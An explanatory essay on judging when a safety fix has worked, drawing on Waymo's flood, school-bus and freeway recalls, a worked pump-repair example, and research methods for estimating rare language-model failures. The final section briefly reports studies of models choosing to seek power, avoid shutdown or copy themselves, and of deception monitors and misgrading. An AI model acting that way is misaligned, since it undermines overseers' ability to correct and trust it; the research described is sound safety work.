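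On this account, nobody ignored the procedure, but the water arrived before the signals it depended on. Debris had clogged the storm drains, which may help explain why the streets flooded so quickly, and blocked drains are hard to predict from a weather forecast.

The same storm submerged several ordinary cars and closed part of a motorway, so human drivers had trouble too. That is a reasonable point in Waymo's favour, but the company had adopted its restrictions specifically to avoid this situation. A second Waymo, carrying the journalist Rachael Knudsen, drove through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. She told WSB-TV that the car had not slowed as much as she expected before hitting the water (*Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue*, 2026).

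Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told the station that the cars might misjudge a flood because heavy rain can scatter the light from their laser sensors and because cars generally lack equipment that measures a puddle's depth precisely. People also struggle to judge depth. Chou said he still trusted Waymo and expected it to solve what he considered small problems. But if he's right about the sensors, a car that reaches a flood despite the weather controls may be unable to tell how dangerous it is.

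### From late pauses to early ones

Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, then in Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. It paused the Texas services because of forecasts, before the severe weather arrived. Service had resumed in some of the cities by the time AccuWeather reported the suspensions. Waymo called the pauses proactive and said it was working on further software safeguards.

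San Francisco flooded on 18 November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that, according to a Waymo spokesman, the company had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. Waymo stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that at least five Waymo cars were stuck in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before Waymo's staff remotely moved her car to the side of the road. The restrictions were meant for severe storms such as this one, which brought the city centre its wettest 18 November since 1918.

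This time Waymo had plenty of warning that a storm was coming and still stopped the service too late for some of its cars. Operators can't know from a rain forecast that a particular junction is under water. Reducing the fleet lowers the number of cars that can get stuck, but it doesn't protect those still driving.

The stranded cars may also have had a different problem from the one in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars blocking junctions, apparently because they would not drive through water. Stopping is usually safer than driving into a creek, but it can trap a passenger or obstruct an ambulance. The recall covers only higher-speed roads, and at least some of these cars stopped at ordinary city junctions. Waymo could therefore repair the recalled defect and still have cars stranded in the next storm.

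Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, pausing its whole Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of heavy rain and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel. A car parked in a depot on high ground can't drive into a flood, so pausing the service in advance is much easier to defend than trying to steer cars around the water.

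It is unclear whether Waymo has filed a final remedy. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), published the same day, mentions the May restrictions and the company's promise of more software safeguards, but no completed fix. Waymo described a software remedy for a separate recall, over freeway construction zones, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

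### Late signals and misread signals

The MAX pilots had too many signals, and Waymo's signal in Atlanta came too late. In both cases, the people who wrote the procedure knew the right action but were less successful at making sure that a person or system could detect when it was needed.

An organisation can deal with a late signal by acting on an earlier, less certain one, but it will then have more false alarms. If Waymo paused whenever a reliable forecast gave a 10% chance of flooding, nine out of ten pauses would be unnecessary. That may be acceptable for a taxi service, but it is harder to accept for a hospital or a power station. Staff who have responded to nine false alarms may also be slow to respond to the tenth alarm, and a company under commercial pressure may raise the threshold for acting again after a few quiet months.

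Additional warnings do little for a crew that already has several alarms to interpret. The NTSB recommended systems that would show pilots the most urgent action when many alerts appear together. It compared the MAX crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew realize that ice had blocked the airspeed probes. French investigators had recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study a dedicated warning for such cases. They rated the regulator's response "partially adequate", and the recommendation was closed by February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian crash.

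Making the response automatic can avoid both problems if the automatic system has a reliable signal of its own. MCAS was automatic, and it failed because it relied on one bad sensor. At the pump site, the owner could leave the standby pump connected and fit a float switch that starts it when the water rises. The pump would then start without anyone having to find the right page or walk through a flooded yard, and the crew could test the switch in the tank. The owner should still keep the guard's procedure in case the switch jams, and give the guard an alarm that doesn't depend on the same float.

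## Watching a closed fix and reopening it

The owner of the flood-prone site still has to decide when to return the hired standby pump. He may pay for it for decades if he keeps it until the repaired pump has survived several floods. But if he returns it the day the crew finishes, the site will depend entirely on a repair that has never been tested in a flood.

He can avoid both by closing the repair conditionally. The crew's work and the monthly progress reports end, but the closing record lists the interim measures that stay in place, the evidence needed to lift them, and the events that would reopen the file.

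### Interim measures that outlast the work

The Washington Administrative Code's *Corrective action program*, which took effect in December 2024, gives oil refineries 18 months to complete a corrective action after an incident investigation and 30 months after most other safety analyses. Work that requires a process to shut down can wait for the next scheduled shutdown. A refinery that can't meet its deadline must keep interim safeguards "sufficient to ensure employee safety and health" until it makes the permanent correction. It must also record the reason for the delay, set a new date, and make both available to affected employees.

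This is a good rule for late repairs because it stops a refinery from leaving a hazard unaddressed while it waits for parts. But the duty to keep the safeguards ends once the permanent correction is in place, even if nobody has evidence that the correction works. At the pump site, an equivalent rule would let the owner return the standby pump that same afternoon. A stricter rule could require the refinery to keep the safeguards until it had such evidence, though for a rare hazard that might take decades.

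Lifting restrictions in stages is a compromise. A robotaxi company that has repaired its software might first send the cars out with safety drivers, then without them on a tenth of its routes, and then everywhere. Proving the fix takes just as many demands with a smaller fleet, and they accumulate more slowly, but fewer cars fail before anyone notices a problem. If the company takes a week to spot a bad fix, a tenth of the fleet will have had about a tenth as many failures as the full fleet would have.

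Each stage should end after a set number of demands instead of on a set date. The same applies to the review after closure, which the pump's owner could hold after the fourth flood. He can work out the number from what the restriction costs.

### What a restriction is worth

Suppose each failure of the pump in a flood would cost $500 million. If the fault remains, the pump fails about 0.03 times a year, for an expected loss of $15 million a year. The engineers think there is a 20% chance that the repair had no effect, so the expected loss after the repair is $3 million a year.

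The crew then runs a substitute test that all good repairs and 10% of useless ones pass. Out of 100 such repairs, 80 are good and pass, and two of the 20 useless ones also pass. A repair that passes therefore has a two in 82 chance of being useless, or about 2.4%, and the expected loss falls to about $0.37 million a year.

The owner can compare these figures with the cost of the restriction. If the standby pump costs $1 million a year and would prevent the whole loss, he should keep it until the repair passes the test, then return the pump. At $5 million a year, the pump would not be worth hiring even before the test. At $0.2 million, it would be worth keeping even after the repair passes.

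| Change to the example | Expected yearly loss before the test | Expected yearly loss after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $0.37 million |
| The engineers are only 50% confident in the repair | $7.5 million | $1.36 million |
| The engineers are 95% confident | $0.75 million | $0.08 million |
| The test misses half of useless repairs | $3 million | $1.67 million |
| Floods come every 50 years | $0.6 million | $0.07 million |
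| A failure costs $5 billion | $30 million | $3.7 million |

If the restriction costs $1 million, the decision after a pass changes in three of these cases. The owner should keep the standby pump if the engineers started out only 50% confident, if the test misses half of useless repairs, or if a failure costs $5 billion. The test's miss rate is the easiest of these to get wrong, because a crew that has never run the unrepaired pump in the tank is only guessing that it is 10%.

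The test is also worth about $0.5 million for each year the owner would otherwise have kept the restriction. Without the test, he pays $1 million a year for the standby pump. If he runs it, there is an 82% chance that the repair passes and his yearly cost falls to $0.37 million, and an 18% chance that it fails and he keeps paying $1 million while the crew tries again. His expected cost is then $0.48 million a year.

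If he can't test the repair, he can wait for floods. The standby pump stops being worth $1 million a year once he is about 93% sure the repair works. Three floods without a failure would make him 92% sure, and four would make him 94% sure, so he should hold the review after the fourth. He would wait about forty years on average for the fourth flood, which is a strong argument for building the tank.

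This comparison assumes that the restriction works. If the guard would start the standby pump in time for only half of stalls, it is worth half as much, or $1.5 million a year before the test. The comparison also treats a $500 million loss as a cost that the owner can average over many years. If one such loss would bankrupt the owner, he should pay more than the average to avoid it. If a failure would mainly hurt the neighbours, the owner will be tempted to leave out their losses, so he should not do the calculation alone.

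### Writing the triggers down

People find it easier to agree on what would count as failure before it happens. After an incident, the manager who closed the file has a reason to call it a different problem, and the staff have other work. The closing record for the pump could include a short list of triggers:

| Event after closure | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| The pump stalls in a flood, even if it restarts | Reopens the repair and brings back the standby pump the same day |
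| The pump runs through a flood without stalling | Records one demand, and holds a review after the fourth |
| A flood is deeper or carries more silt than the tank test did | Inspects the pump before the next flood |
| The same model of pump fails at another site | Finds out whether the cause applies here |
| A year passes without a flood | Checks that the automatic log still works, and tests the pump for ageing |

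The first trigger includes a stall that did no damage, because a near miss shows that a fix has failed with the least harm. NASA had such a warning in October 2002, when foam came off the space shuttle's bipod ramp. A written trigger that stopped launches after any foam loss from that ramp would have applied before Columbia's last flight. Somebody also has to be responsible for watching, or nobody will notice the warning, as happened with the wheel temperatures on Field Hill.

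One failure in a flood is enough to reopen the pump repair, because floods are so rare and a failure does so much damage. A fix that is called on thousands of times a month needs a threshold for reopening, since even a good one will occasionally fail. Suppose a robotaxi company accepts one illegal pass for every 10,000 stopped school buses, and its cars encounter 5,000 a month. It reopens the fix after three or more illegal passes in a month. A fleet that just meets the target has about a 1.4% chance of reaching three in any one month, or 16% over a year. A fleet ten times worse has an 88% chance of reaching three in the first month. The company should still investigate every illegal pass, because a single one can reveal a new cause.

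### The cost of never closing

If a site leaves every untested fix open, the list will grow too long to review properly. A site that opens 20 corrective actions a year and closes none will have 200 after ten years, and a monthly meeting that gives each one ten minutes would take 33 hours. The people at the meeting will skim the list instead, and a pump that stalled last week will get no more attention than a handrail repaired in the first year.

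Long lists also discourage reporting. A supervisor who knows that each report will create a permanent obligation has a reason to handle the next problem without reporting it, which makes a lack of reports after a fix even weaker evidence that the fix worked. Long lists also create pressure to close entries because they are old, as happened with the O-ring entry before Challenger's last flight.

Conditional closure answers most of these objections if the organisation keeps two lists. One holds fixes that still need work, which managers discuss regularly. The other holds finished fixes that await a demand, which need no discussion until a trigger occurs. The second list can still grow without limit, so the owner should take a fix off it when the hazard disappears, for example after moving the switchboard upstairs.

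### Waymo's school-bus recall

American road safety law has no conditional closure of this kind. If a problem continues after a recall, NHTSA has to decide whether to open a recall query, and Waymo's recall over school buses shows how long that can take.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars would stop and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its software included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release deployed widely in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and drive it on to clear the road.

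Waymo found the fault in October, validated a software change, and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. This work was complete before Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, so it had no owners to notify or repairs left to track. The filing linked the fault to 12 citations, all from before 15 November, and to no collisions.

Schools had reported more incidents than that. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* counts 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Some of these may not have led to a citation, but the difference could also mean that the problem had several causes and Waymo had fixed only one.

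Austin's school district soon doubted the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Those incidents are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the update took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet and some of the cars may not have had it yet. Wilkins provides stronger evidence in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, reporting that the district logged at least one violation after that date.

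As an interim measure, the district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children travel to and from school, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo declined. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers in this important area".

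An eight-hour daily restriction is expensive for a taxi company, and Waymo may have judged correctly that the remaining risk was small. But Waymo was weighing its own costs against a risk to children, so the district had good reason not to leave that judgment to the company. The restriction would also have prevented nearly all the encounters with school buses that could show whether the fix worked. Putting safety drivers in the cars during school hours would have protected the children while still allowing those encounters.

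### A violation with a different cause

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its empty cars approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

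The software fault from the autumn apparently played no part in this. The car waited as it should have, and a person gave it the wrong answer. An engineer could correctly say that the update worked, because it removed the fault, but a parent could also correctly say that Waymo's cars still passed school buses. A decision about whether to lift a restriction should depend on whether the original problem has been solved, as the parent would judge it.

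Five human drivers also passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point that people are a low standard to beat. That comparison helps in judging whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't show that a particular defect is gone.

### The recall query

NHTSA opened its query on 6 November 2026 (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*), almost a year after Waymo had finished the update. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the remedy, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, somewhat fewer than the recall filing listed. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

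Most incidents came after the remedy, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that the remedy was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the period afterwards lasted nearly a year. More people were also looking for violations by then. Twelve incidents in two months followed by 15 in a year would be a large improvement, even though most of them came after the remedy.

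Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is better evidence than most quiet periods. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reports about 1.5 violations a week in Austin up to 20 November 2025. The period from the start of April to the query included roughly 20 school weeks, allowing for a long summer holiday. At the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time, and chance could not plausibly explain a fall to none. Even at a rate of one a month, the probability of no violations would be only about 1%.

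These estimates assume that the cars kept meeting buses as often as before and that the district kept catching violations. Violations can also go uncited. The first event in Waymo's chronology, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and the company found it by monitoring its cars.

Waymo's reply also gives little evidence that the November 2025 update worked. If the citations stopped only in March 2026, they probably continued for about four months after the update was complete. A later change, such as new software or better instructions for remote staff, may have ended them. NHTSA needs to know what ended them, because a future update could undo an improvement that nobody has identified.

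The missing figure is the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars have met. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state this number for each vehicle (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). With it, anyone could apply the rule of three. If the cars had met 10,000 stopped buses since March without passing one illegally, the 95% upper limit on the rate of illegal passes would be about three in 10,000. If they had met 300, it would be one in 100.

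Mileage is a poor substitute for a count of encounters with school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, but most of those miles would have had no school bus in sight. Waymo's logs could also miss some encounters, since a car that fails to recognise a bus may not record the encounter. The cameras on the buses would provide an independent count.

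Tesla's Autopilot recall raised the separate question of whether the remedy would be switched on when drivers needed it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update that added alerts and controls. NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had the new software. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A count of updated cars therefore overstated how many had the full protection. Waymo doesn't have this problem because it owns its fleet, so its installation figures are more informative.

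### Back onto the freeway

Waymo did keep a restriction in place while it repaired another fault, but lifted it too early twice in 2026. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reimposed the restriction the next day, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA.

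The second restriction had a better condition for ending, and Waymo reacted quickly. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. According to the amended report to NHTSA, the software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks and let remote staff do more to help a car that enters them.

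The cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A review 90 days after freeway driving resumed would have taken place on 23 September, before any of these incidents, so reviewers might well have judged the fix effective.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes the two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

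On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It almost certainly includes cars that Waymo had repaired in June. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, which Rivers takes to be the whole driverless fleet. At the end of November Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

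It's less certain that the June software failed at its own task. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributes the new recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue. A lane can close for reasons other than roadworks. But the incident on 5 November looks very much like those in May, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* says the DMV described the November incidents as coming after corrective actions for the earlier ones.

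Filing a new recall puts the fault on record and requires another remedy. But it leaves the June recall looking like a success, with every vehicle repaired within two weeks. Anyone who counts recalls will see one finished and one in progress, even though the second may be needed because the first didn't work. Regulators could correct this by requiring manufacturers to name, in a new recall, any earlier one whose repaired vehicles show the same problem.

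The DMV requires more to lift its ban than NHTSA's rules require to complete a recall. A report that every car has new software would not be enough, because Waymo has to demonstrate that it has taken "effective corrective actions", which includes providing evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

This condition could have kept Waymo from gathering the evidence it needed, since the best evidence about freeways comes from driving on them. CBS News reports that the company planned to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which lets the cars encounter real construction zones with less risk than driving with no one at the wheel. But when a specialist brakes early, Waymo can't observe what the car would have done next. It would have to reconstruct each intervention from the car's data and count it as a failure if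 the car was heading into a closed lane. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one construction zone in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without such a failure.

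## Measuring whether a rare AI failure has been fixed

The developer of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can test it on 3,000 prompts in a few minutes, while Waymo may need months to collect 3,000 encounters with construction zones. The developer therefore avoids much of the waiting that makes other fixes hard to check. But a popular model answers so many prompts that a failure that occurs once in a million answers can matter, and a test of ordinary size will almost never reveal it.

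Suppose a chatbot occasionally recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, and its developer has 50 reported conversations where this happened. The developer could retrain the model on correct answers, which changes the model itself. It could add a filter, a separate program that checks each prompt or answer and blocks the bad ones. It could change the instructions the model receives before every conversation, for example to send questions about doses to a pharmacist. Or it could restrict access by switching off medical answers for the general public.

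The restriction is the easiest of these to verify, because the developer only has to check that the model no longer answers medical questions. Like Waymo's weather restrictions, though, it leaves the fault in place. The developer can test a filter separately by giving it stored examples of bad answers. If it blocks 299 out of 299, it probably misses fewer than 1%. If the model recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, the model and filter together would then fail less than once in a million. This estimate holds only if the stored examples resemble future failures, and the filter may miss bad answers that are unusually worded. Retraining and new instructions can affect any answer, so the developer has to test the whole model again after either change.

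### Why rerunning the failed prompts proves little

An unfixed model can pass a rerun of the 50 prompts that failed. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If each prompt produces a dangerous dose in 1% of attempts, an unfixed model will pass a single rerun of all 50 about 60% of the time. This is regression to the mean again, since the prompts are on the list only because they happened to fail. The developer can guard against it by first running each prompt several hundred times on the old model, just as the pump crew could run the unrepaired pump in the tank.

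A rerun can also come back clean because the fix covers only those prompts. Retraining on 50 conversations may correct the model's responses in those conversations but not when a user asks the same question about a child, in Spanish, or after an hour of unrelated talk. A narrow fix and a general one would both pass, so the developer can't use the rerun to distinguish them.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low failure rate on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate on similar prompts.

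New prompts make a better test, as long as the people who made the fix have not seen them. If a narrow fix leaves 20% of similar prompts failing, 20 new prompts would all pass only about 1% of the time. The developer would learn more from those 20 prompts than from thousands of reruns of the original 50, but they would not reveal a failure that remains on only one similar prompt in 10,000.

### How many clean answers are enough

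The developer needs about three million answers without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, by the rule of three. A person who spent a minute checking each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automated judge is much faster but makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in three million answers. If it misses half of the bad answers, the developer needs six million clean results instead of three million.

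Even a model that passes this test can fail often. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

Published tests are usually much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives several examples from AI developers. OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of the answers. A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found no misgrading by a retrained version of o4-mini in 2,800 attempts. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a misgrading rate as high as about one in 930.

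A rate of one in a million can also mean either that one prompt in a million fails every time or that every prompt fails once in a million attempts. In the first case the developer has to find the bad prompt, while in the second any prompt can fail, depending on the random choice of words in the answer. Researchers have developed ways to estimate both kinds of rate from far fewer than three million answers.

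### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A prompt that got a clean answer may still have been close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that have not yet appeared. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, say 1,000, from the same source as those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour. Researchers can sample many answers to the prompt, or calculate the probability of one specific bad answer from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.
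3. Keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
4. Fit a trend to those ten and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

The trend comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If a prompt's probability of failure is p, its score is -log(-log p). For many distributions, the highest scores fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability by the same proportion.

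In the invented example below, that proportion is a quarter. The first two probabilities are 10^(-4) and 10^(-3), so the next is 10^(-2.25).

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Extrapolated |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Extrapolated |

Sampling one answer from each of the first 1,000 prompts would very probably have found no failures. By extrapolating, the developer can estimate that a million prompts would include at least one that produces a failure in about one of every 20 answers.

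Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several of Anthropic's Claude models, they used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Many of these misses involved probabilities too small to matter much, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

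The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. This is an advantage because an underestimate can lead someone to close a fix that hasn't worked. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts in that test were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

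They also tried the method on choices that might show a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They tested the model under a small sample of standing instructions, then predicted how likely it would be to make the bad choice under the worst instructions in a much larger set. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

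The longest extrapolations by Jones and colleagues covered three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six, and they expect the trend to hold that far but have not shown that it does. They also assumed that the test prompts and the later ones came from the same source. A developer can easily break that assumption after a fix by measuring the same 1,000 prompts again. It probably retrained the model to handle the ten worst, so the trend will improve even if similar prompts still fail. The developer needs a fresh sample for the second measurement.

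### Borrowing failures from an altered model

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on a single prompt, given that its choice of words is random. Researchers collect answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

Suppose the altered chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 100 out of 1,000 answers. The two models' word probabilities show that each of those bad answers is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model than from the real one. Each therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The total is 0.1 failures in 1,000 answers, so the real model fails about once in 10,000 answers. Finding 100 failures by testing the real model directly would have taken about a million answers.

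Researchers can apply the correction only to failures that the altered model produces. Suppose the real chatbot also confuses milligrams with grams twice in 10,000 answers, but the altered one almost never does. The researchers would usually report one failure in 10,000 when the true rate is three in 10,000. In a few batches, the altered model would confuse the units once, and the correction would weight that failure so heavily that the estimate would be far too high.

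Angell and colleagues used this method on five fairly small open models and 313 harmful requests. They first showed that one answer per request is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. Taking more samples also changed which of two models looked safer.

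A measurement of how many requests produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 depends heavily on the automated judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would appear to have failed. The judge was probably better than that, since the same procedure found harmful answers to only 18% of requests when applied to another model, Olmo-3-7B. But developers using such a test should have people read the flagged answers.

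Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to produce estimates that matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also combined the method with extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of much rarer events, down to one in a billion. They trained the altered model in small steps and limited each step to keep the model from producing the event in only a few easy ways. In one set of tests on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, their method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Even including the training of the altered model,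 the method reduced total computation by a factor of more than 800.

Most of those events were appearances of a particular word in a short passage, which Yang and colleagues chose because they could calculate the true probability another way. A dangerous dose is harder to define than a word and can appear in many more forms. The savings in computing shrank quickly as the events became more complicated. When three words all had to appear in any order, the method reduced computing by a factor of 11 at best. For the more common combinations, training the altered model took more computing than it saved.

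### Approaching the failure in stages

Staged sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by splitting it into a series of more common events. The developer draws 1,000 prompts, scores each answer by how close it is to the failure, and keeps the prompts with the worst tenth of answers. It then makes random variations on those prompts, discards any whose answers score below the cut-off, and again keeps the worst tenth. If it reaches the failure after six stages, which take about 6,000 prompts in total, the estimated probability is one tenth to the sixth power, or one in a million.

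The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Answer length works well, because 5,000 words is closer to 10,000 than 500 is. Recommending a fatal dose is harder to score this way, because a chatbot either does it or doesn't, and there may be no obvious way to rank the safe answers by how close they came to failing.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) chose two behaviours with a natural score, excessive length and repetition in answers. Their tool, RareTrap, needs only prompts and answers, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model. They applied it to ten open models, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length, with as few as 200 evaluations. But RareTrap generates its prompts from random numbers instead of taking them from real users. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results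 are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting rates in deployment.

A different version works on the numbers inside a model instead of its text. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested it on very small models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular word-piece becoming the model's top choice, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier researchers had established the true rates by running more than four billion random inputs.

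Some of the older methods Parulekar and Liu compared often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events, because their search had found no input that caused the event. A developer could easily mistake this for proof of a perfect fix. Another method avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and sometimes badly wrong when its assumptions about the model's internal numbers were poor.

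The new method won or tied when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the method that tended to estimate too high did better when underestimates counted much more heavily. The second result seems more relevant to closing a dangerous failure, since an underestimate leaves the public exposed while an overestimate means extra work for the developer.

### Measuring a model before and after a fix

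A good estimate of one model's failure rate doesn't show whether a fix lowered it. Among these 2026 papers, only *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* sets out to measure a model's failure rate before and after a fix. Its main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model, writing a line of code that compares two secret passwords. An ordinary comparison can leak information through the time it takes, so the researchers retrained the model to use a secure function.

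Both versions of the model failed so rarely that 2,000 answers from each typically contained no failures, which was too few to tell which version failed less often. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand answers to confirm by direct counting that retraining had helped.

Their more efficient method uses the difference between the original and retrained models to build a series of artificial models in which the failure is increasingly common. An automatic scan picks one of these models without anyone having to judge answers. The researchers then judge about 1,000 of that model's answers. The share that fail gives the failure rate at that point, and they use the word probabilities in the failed answers to work out how fast the rate is changing. They use both figures to extend a straight line back to the original and retrained models.

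Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Direct counting with a similar number of judged answers would have found no failures in 30 of 49 cases.

Reichherzer and colleagues also tried longer pieces of code from a security benchmark. The original model failed on these too often to need a special method for measuring rare failures, so they compared an earlier and a later stage of the same retraining. The improvements in this table are calculated from the rates they report.

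| Security weakness | Failure rate, earlier stage | Failure rate, later stage | Improvement by direct count | Improvement by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausting a system's resources | 2.9% | 0.019% | 153-fold | 94-fold |
| Weak encryption | 0.72% | 0.009% | 80-fold | 52-fold |
| Unsafe file loading | 0.43% | 0.010% | 43-fold | 74-fold |
| Predictable encryption input | 0.39% | 0.012% | 33-fold | 125-fold |
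| Unchecked digital signature | 1.4% | 0.11% | 13-fold | 11-fold |

The method correctly showed a large improvement every time, but in one case it overstated the improvement almost fourfold. If each of two estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, their ratio can be wrong by a factor of nine. A developer could reasonably use the method to tell a fix that works from one that does nothing, but not to prove that a fix has halved the failure rate.

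Importance sampling did worse when retraining left a kind of failure that the altered model seldom produced. For the later stage of the encryption-input task, its estimate was about a hundredth of the true rate. Detecting this problem in advance requires the direct counts that the method is meant to replace.

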